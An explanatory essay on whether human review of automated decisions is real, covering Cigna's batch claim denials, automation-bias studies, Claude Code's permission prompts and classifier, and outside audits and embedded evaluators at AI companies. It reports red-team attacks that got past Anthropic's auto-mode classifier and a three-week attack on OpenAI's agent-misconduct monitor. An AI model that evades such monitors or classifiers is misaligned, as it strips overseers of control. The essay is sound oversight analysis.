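A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision, however briefly. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments, and banks use the score when they decide on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract, as the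 law firm Michalsons reports. It rejected the argument that SCHUFA only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first interpretation of the article. The ruling also matters outside credit. For example, if a recruiter almost always rejects applicants whom a program scores badly, the scoring may count as the decision even though a human sends the letter. The judges left the referring German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed SCHUFA's practice.

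The European Commission later proposed changes to Article 22. A draft compromise among the member states left these changes out, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review claims before the company refuses them on medical grounds. A California law that took effect in January 2025 also bars insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to software, and requires a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make them. Such laws establish who must sign a refusal, but it is much harder to enforce what the doctor must do before signing.

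### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused claims. A system called PXDX compared the patient's diagnosis with the test or procedure and flagged combinations the company did not accept. A company doctor could then reject those claims on medical grounds without opening the patients' files. PXDX was far simpler than a language model, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves an AI's recommendations.

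Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read five words in that time. The doctors spent about 100 hours on these claims in total, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken to spend five minutes on each.

One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused about 60,000 claims in a single month. If she had done nothing else for 21 eight-hour days, she would have had ten seconds for each claim, enough to read about 40 words. Spending five minutes on each would have required 30 doctors. Becker's' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's description of the routine: "We literally click and submit." The doctor said rejecting 50 claims took ten seconds, a rate at which Dopke's 60,000 refusals would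 have taken three hours and 20 minutes.

Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify the coding on claims, according to The Hospitalist. It has also said that these reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Refusing to pay for a blood test is less dangerous than preventing one, but the patient still receives the bill. The coding argument is stronger, because if a claim simply has the wrong code, a doctor who read the whole file might reach the same result, and the patient would lose nothing from the quick review. But then the software has made the decision, and the doctor's signature only meets a requirement of state rules. The signature also hides any case in which the file would have explained an unusual test.

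Appeals do little to correct this. Insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of the refusals, or about 98,000, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour. By contrast, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mostly older people, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for a procedure, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reported in May 2023. Roughly 16% of these refusals were therefore reversed, and nobody knows how many of the refusals that patients did not appeal would also have been reversed. These refusals did not necessarily go through PXDX, and patients have more reason to appeal when they still need a procedure than when they are disputing a past bill.

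The Medicare figures came from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and demanded documents from Cigna. State and federal regulators were also examining the practice. Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in a federal court in California, arguing that state rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. That same month, two years after ProPublica published its article, a witness filed it as testimony with the North Dakota Legislature (2025).

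### How many errors reviewers catch

Cigna's doctors had no time to check anything. Experiments can show whether people check decisions better when they have a few minutes and see the evidence.

Concern about human oversight of automation dates back to at least 1983. In *Ironies of automation*, published that year, Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to monitor a machine and take over when it fails, while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) includes that paper in its reading list, along with a 2012 review of automation bias in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of mistake that researchers have since distinguished. People follow wrong advice (errors of commission), and they overlook problems that the machine did not mention (errors of omission).

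*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors using AI, including a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested whether radiologists follow wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

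| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy. But the system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is much worse than the systems hospitals use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in a clinic. In another study that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

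Omissions may be harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to think again. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

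Training does not always stop people from being misled by AI errors, though Article 14 relies partly on awareness. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Half could consult a language model whose answers contained serious planted errors in three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

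How often people correct an AI seems to depend a good deal on how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The deployer can change the amount of work fairly easily. If approving a refusal takes one click and reversing it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, the software company and the insurer have made it easier to agree with the AI.

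Some evidence is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of those nine studies used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without the bias all had experts doing their own kind of work. Other studies did find the bias in such experts, but the evidence for it was much weaker. People with something at stake may well check more carefully than the laboratory results suggest, although the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts too.

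The best real-world result comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas. Radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers found between screenings, which can be a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

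A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, but checking an AI's diagnosis of a complicated illness takes nearly as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps doctors in screening but not in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested that explanation. In a trial of 50 doctors working on written cases, those who could use the older model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A human reviewer can therefore also do harm by ignoring good advice, a risk that laws on human oversight rarely consider.

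### Loss of skill

To catch an AI's mistakes, a reviewer must be able to do the task without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, provided the first direct evidence that doctors may lose this ability. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that highlights polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months after.

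The drop of six percentage points was unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients in each period could have caused part of the drop. For example, if doctors preferred to use the software on higher-risk patients, the patients who had ordinary colonoscopies would have had fewer adenomas.

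A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
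|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors performed no better or worse afterwards than at the start. The performance of the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to the doctors in Poland, barely changed. The trial was large enough to show that a decline as steep as the Polish one was unlikely among experienced doctors, but not to rule out a smaller one.

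Both results may be right. Norway's experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch software errors has good reason to measure their unassisted performance regularly, but present evidence does not justify assuming that their skills have declined.

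### Approving a coding agent's actions

The largest body of data on people approving AI decisions now comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before taking actions that could do damage, so each user reviewed its actions many times a day.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections probably happen because the user wanted something different, not because the plan was dangerous, but people evidently do read what Claude proposes when the question is worth their time.

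Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to find out whether people notice danger. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

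Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier that it calls auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%), including 800 that a person had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed. Together, the two checks would have caught 943 (89.6%) and missed the other 110 dangerous commands.

Programmers may do better in their daily work, because the testers, like the paid online workers in the automation-bias studies, had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let its agents run longer. It separately analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the test result, but the analysis covers only flagged sessions, a model graded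 them, and users who choose auto mode may do different work.

Many users had stopped approving commands one by one. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would run unchecked.

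In August Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier stops actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The safety firm Apollo Research designed attacks to defeat the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

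This moves users from approving each step to approving exceptions, a change experienced users had already been making. In February 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reported that new users let Claude run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the longest sessions had nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted Claude more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting takes attention, so it is better evidence of oversight than a click on "approve", but it can come too late to stop a harmful command, such as one that deletes a database.

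### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Because the policies assume they can, an agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable algorithm can keep it by adding an employee who approves its results.

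Having an employee check decisions also makes it easier to shift the blame. When something goes wrong, the software company can say that a person made the decision, and the agency can discipline that person. Similarly, at Cigna, a private company, a refusal under a doctor's name looks like a medical judgement, and any complaint about it seems to concern that doctor, even though the people who designed the system and the workload made the important choices.

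Green proposes that institutions oversee algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that the people who check Google's decisions to close Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

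His argument about evidence is persuasive. If an agency claims that its staff will catch an algorithm's mistakes, it should have to show that they do, as a drug company has to show that a drug works. The argument is less persuasive as a reason for governments to drop the individual check. A review before adoption examines the system in general and can't help an applicant whose circumstances nobody foresaw. Agencies may also learn to write justifications that satisfy reviewers, and an approved system may behave differently after an update. The proposal covers only governments, so it would not apply to an insurer like Cigna.

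### Ways to make checking work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of the failures come from badly designed reviewing, and several remedies have some evidence behind them.

Better displays are the most popular idea, but an explanation from the AI doesn't always help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, and they reduce this only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. For example, a paragraph on why an insurance claim fails the policy may just sound convincing, but a reviewer can see in seconds whether the policy clause matches the line of the hospital bill if the display puts them side by side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged an AI that they knew to be right most of the time, and concludes that giving such judges useful help is difficult.

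Reviewers can also decide before they see the AI's answer, which reduces over-reliance on the AI but takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. A deployer could ask for this in a random tenth of cases to measure how often the AI and an independent person disagree.

Reviewers need to know how often the system is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the models looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews. When told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in nine cases. People may not behave like models, but the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions in a row had a similar reason to check less carefully.

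Planting errors among the cases keeps reviewers alert and measures how many errors they catch. Airport security services, for example, insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch. An insurer could mix in invented claims with wrong recommendations, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and make sure that none of those recommendations takes effect. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 planted errors, by the sample-size formula used for moderators. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, with one planted error in every 100, would need 192 working days to see that many, so the test works better for teams than for individuals. The test can also overstate detection rates, as it did in research cited by *Counting the Bandages*, presumably because real errors are often subtler.

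A time budget sets how many cases a person may decide in a day. A limit of 100 claims a day would have exposed Cigna's practice at once, since it would have allowed one doctor about 2,100 refusals a month instead of 60,000. But a minimum time per case doesn't ensure that reviewers spend it reading. Software can log whether they opened the file, which is a better sign that they reviewed the case.

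Rewards matter because disagreeing with the AI usually has drawbacks for the reviewer. A reviewer who reverses a refusal may have to explain why, work more slowly than colleagues and take the blame if the reversal was wrong. An employer could count justified reversals in a reviewer's favour. Rewarding every disagreement would be a mistake, since reviewers would soon find reasons to disagree with good recommendations. Planted errors help here too, because the employer knows which recommendations the reviewer should have disagreed with.

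### A short test for real oversight

Anyone told that a person approves an AI's decisions can ask whether that person has enough information, time, competence and authority, and whether there is a record of how often they disagree with the AI. The table applies these five questions to Cigna's batch denials, as ProPublica described them, and to the permission requests in Claude Code.

| What to ask | Cigna's batch denials | Claude Code's permission requests |
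|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer see the facts of the case? | No, the patient's file stayed closed | Partly, the user sees the command |
| Is there time to check? | No, 1.2 seconds on average | Yes for one request, doubtful for hundreds a day |
| Could the reviewer do the task alone? | Yes, probably, as a doctor | Depends on the user |
| Can the reviewer refuse without penalty? | Unknown | Yes |
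| How often does the reviewer disagree? | Unpublished | 3% of requests, 39% of plans |

The disagreement rate is the easiest of these to publish, and Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor it as a safety indicator, though nobody has yet tested how well it works as one. It has to be read together with the system's own error rate. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the reviewer catches a share c of those mistakes and wrongly reverses a share w of the correct recommendations, then

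disagreement rate = ec + (1 − e)w

errors that remain = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

As an AI system becomes more accurate, its reviewers have to be more careful about overruling it, because their wrong reversals can outnumber the mistakes they catch. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of mistakes and wrongly reverses 2% of correct recommendations. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer disagrees with it 7.8% of the time and cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.8%. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer disagrees 2.6% of the time and raises the error rate from 1% to 2.4%.

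If reviewers almost never disagree with an AI system, that is a bad sign when the system makes many mistakes, but may be reasonable when it makes very few. A deployer can find out how often its system is wrong by re-checking a random sample of cases, as moderation teams do, with the AI's recommendation hidden. Without this check, the deployer doesn't know whether its reviewers are helping.

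## How outside auditors and regulators examine AI services

An insurer can find out how often its software is wrong by re-checking a random sample of its cases, but its customers have to trust the insurer's account of the result. In an audit, people outside the company do the checking.

A useful audit needs criteria, access, evidence, independence and a published finding. For example, an examiner checking whether an insurer's doctors really review the claims that its software recommends refusing might use the criterion that a doctor must open the patient's file before refusing a claim. Without such a rule, she could report that the doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a claim, as Cigna's did, and the insurer could reply that nobody had set a minimum.

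Suppose an insurer uses AI to help decide claims and requires a doctor to open the file before any refusal. An outside auditor checking this rule needs the logs and claims files, because the procedures manual describes only what the doctors are supposed to do. The auditor should also choose the sample, such as 300 random refusals, because the insurer would choose its best ones. If a doctor had opened the file in all 300 cases, the auditor could be 95% confident that the doctors broke the rule in no more than about 1% of refusals. The auditor must be able to report a bad result without losing money or future work, and the findings must be released outside the insurer for patients to use them.

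Few examinations of AI services have all of this. The table compares five kinds, starting with what the examiner gets to see.

| Examination | What the examiner sees | Who picks and pays the examiner | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures, and records that staff follow them | The company | A certificate |
| Yearly audit under the EU's Digital Services Act | Internal data, premises and staff of a very large service | The company | The report, without confidential parts |
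| Bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 | Numbers of applicants and of those selected | The employer or the software vendor | A summary with the ratios |
| Compulsory questions from a regulator | The company's written answers | The regulator does the work itself | A summary of the answers |
| Evaluators placed inside an AI company | Internal tools, documents and staff | The company picks them, and some take no fee | The evaluators' report, without redacted parts |

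### Certifying the procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI, decide which of the standard's 38 controls apply to it and justify leaving out the others. A certification body first reads the documents, then checks on site whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate.

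A certificate is evidence that somebody is responsible for the AI, that the company has thought about what could go wrong and that it keeps records. It doesn't show that the AI's outputs are right, because the certifier examines how the system is managed and doesn't check a sample of its decisions. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

Cigna's batch denials might easily have complied with such a system. If the procedure is that a doctor signs every refusal, a file of signed refusals shows that staff follow it. The standard also requires the company to monitor performance, so a good certifier would ask how it knows whether the reviews are any good. But the company chooses the measure, and it could choose the share of refusals with a doctor's signature, which would have been 100%.

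### Yearly audits of very large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the biggest online services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The company must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The fee must not depend on the result, and the auditors must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row.

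The auditors reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative for each obligation. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the service met dozens of other obligations, so readers have to look at the separate conclusions to learn how serious the problems were. Several large platforms received a negative opinion in the first round, published in late 2024.

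The findings of those first audits also depended heavily on the criteria. The Act uses loose words such as "timely" and "diligent", and some auditors judged the platforms by definitions that the platforms had supplied. Some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the most disputed questions.

A company that gets anything short of a fully positive opinion has a month to write an implementation report. The report must say how the company will carry out each of the auditors' recommendations, or explain why it won't and what it will do instead, and platforms have given both kinds of response.

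The Act also requires companies to publish transparency reports with figures that auditors can test. These reports must describe the company's use of automated moderation and include indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms must publish them twice a year and include the number of moderators they have for each official EU language. Outsiders would learn a good deal about a claim of human oversight from the moderator numbers, for instance whether anyone reads flagged posts in Maltese.

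In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission designated in its own right. The Commission designated it as a search engine, so the company must have it audited but does not have to count moderators by language, which the Act requires only of platforms. The audit duty starts four months after the Commission notifies the company. The auditors then have up to a year, and the company has another three months to publish the audit, so the first outside audit of ChatGPT may not appear until late 2027 or early 2028.

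Under the Act, a designated service must assess the serious risks it creates, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable measures against them. Auditors could ask OpenAI whether it had assessed the danger of conversations like Allan Brooks's, what it had done to reduce that danger and how it knew whether the measures worked. They are unlikely to reconsider individual bans, and the Act's rules on user appeals probably don't cover most bans over private chats.

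### Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits that focus almost entirely on a system's results. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the test and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

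The test rests on one calculation, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool recommends interviews for 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

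The law sets no minimum ratio. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a possible sign of discrimination. A ratio of 0.75 would fall below that threshold, but the employer could publish it and keep using the tool.

The ratio also does not measure whether the tool chooses well. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 if the groups were large. In small groups, a single decision can change the result. If the tool in the example had considered 20 applicants from another group, selecting four would give that group a ratio of 1, and selecting three would give it 0.75.

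An average over several employers can hide bias at each of them. The law lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool, as long as the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The table shows an invented example with two employers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 0.71 |
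| Employer B | 140 of 500 (28%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 1.00 |

The ratio is well below four-fifths for men at one employer and for women at the other, yet both could publish a perfect result.

A larger gap is in the law's definition of the tools it covers. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer who decides that its recruiters merely consider the score does not need an audit, so the employer's own claim of human oversight exempts the system from the law.

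This probably explains much of what Wright, Muenster and colleagues found in *Null Compliance* (2024). Among 391 employers, they found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices to applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an examination of the city department that enforces New York City's law on hiring tools. The department mostly waited for complaints before acting, and it had received only two about hiring tools in about two years. Misrouted calls may be one reason for the low number, as three out of four of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline went to the wrong place. Applicants also have little way of knowing that a tool rejected them.

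The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Nobody had tested these in a hearing, but a few doubtful cases could not explain the gap between 3% and 53%. The law provides for fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation. These fines give employers little reason to comply if they expect never to be checked.

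### Questions a company must answer

A regulator can order companies to describe what they do instead of waiting for complaints. On 16 October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent such orders to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, which offer AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or role-play). eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers, which cover July to September 2025.

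eSafety asked how many people worked on safety and moderation, what the companies did when users broke the rules, how they checked ages, and whether software checked what users typed and what the models produced. It also asked for the error rate of each tool.

Character.AI reported 37 people working on trust and safety, including 16 moderators, 11 of whom were contractors. Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 people, some of them engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated trust and safety staff, though Nomi, which had seven staff in total, said it spent some staff time on safety.

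In the same three months, Character.AI confirmed 5,333 user reports as violations, about 3,200 of them for pornography, 1,500 for child sexual exploitation and 640 for self-harm. That is 58 a day, or fewer than four per moderator, which is manageable. But the total workload is unknown, because eSafety's summary omits how many reports the moderators rejected and how many conversations software flagged. eSafety judged Character.AI's numbers limited for a service with so many users.

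Chub AI told eSafety that it used no tool to check what its models produced, and relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content. Its only check for requests for new child abuse material was a list of forbidden words, which ran on 56% of its models. Nomi did not check for such requests on a third of its models, and did not check outputs on half of them. If a user kept asking for the material, Nomi suspended the account for seven days, which eSafety did not consider appropriate for unlawful material.

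Character.AI ran checks on all the models it should have. But it banned or suspended people who asked for new child abuse material only when a model's answer contained some, and it did not report such requests to the US clearing house for these cases.

None of the companies gave eSafety a usable error rate. Chub AI had none, Nomi had stopped recording them, Chai rated its tools "high, medium or low", and Character.AI said it measured precision and recall but did not provide them in the form eSafety had asked for. The report therefore shows where the companies had tools but not how well they worked. A company with a poor classifier on every model would look better in the report than one with an excellent classifier on half of its models.

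eSafety did not test any of the answers. In one place its findings conflict with what a company told it: eSafety lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm, while Chai said it switched to a model that provided "resources and de-escalation". An hour of testing might have settled this. There is also a contradiction in eSafety's own figures for Nomi. The text puts the share of models without a check for self-harm in their outputs at 17%, and the description of the accompanying chart puts it at 83%. One of the two must be the wrong way round.

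The questions still led to changes. In Australia, Character.AI introduced age checks and ended open-ended chat for people under 18, and Chai stopped offering free access. Nomi said it had improved its detection of child abuse and self-harm material. Australia's binding safety codes, under which eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach, may have prompted these changes as much as the prospect of a published report did. The companies were also small enough to change their services substantially in a few weeks. Chub AI had already blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, about two weeks before the orders went out. Until then, it had shown some of them a message suggesting they use a VPN.

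### Evaluators inside Anthropic

eSafety's staff worked from written answers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six outside researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. They work for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks.

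Anthropic's outside reviewers fall into three levels, with METR at the top. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. METR also gets the access of an employee. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, without revealing what was removed.

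METR's best-known findings about Anthropic come from an earlier project in which METR had weaker publication rights. From mid-August to late October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, records of computing use and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

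METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with significant uncertainty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the redacted version of a report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. For this project, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR discloses this in the published version and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know the conclusion and roughly how much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

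### The risk report that understated the speed-up

The same access let METR compare the public version of an Anthropic risk report with a fuller private one. In the public version, published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the fuller version gave a central estimate of just under two. According to the paper, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

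The public sentence was true if the figure was 1.97, and Anthropic had some reason to choose that wording because it believed its estimate ran high. But the uncertainty ran from 1.3 to 3, so a difference of 0.03 was meaningless, and an ordinary reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that some distance remained. Nobody outside Anthropic could have spotted this without seeing both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of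 progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to reflect them. METR's staff had read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

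### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who test them; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

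A request for a delay could matter a great deal if an evaluator finds a fault in a model that OpenAI is about to release, because a warning that arrives after the release cannot affect the decision to release it. The terms are therefore somewhat weaker than those Anthropic gave METR in October, though much depends on how often OpenAI asks for delays.

One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misconduct, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* lists this exercise in October 2026 and a similar three-week one at Anthropic in March. Both exercises tested whether the monitoring works, which an auditor reviewing written procedures would normally assume.

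### The European Commission's powers over models

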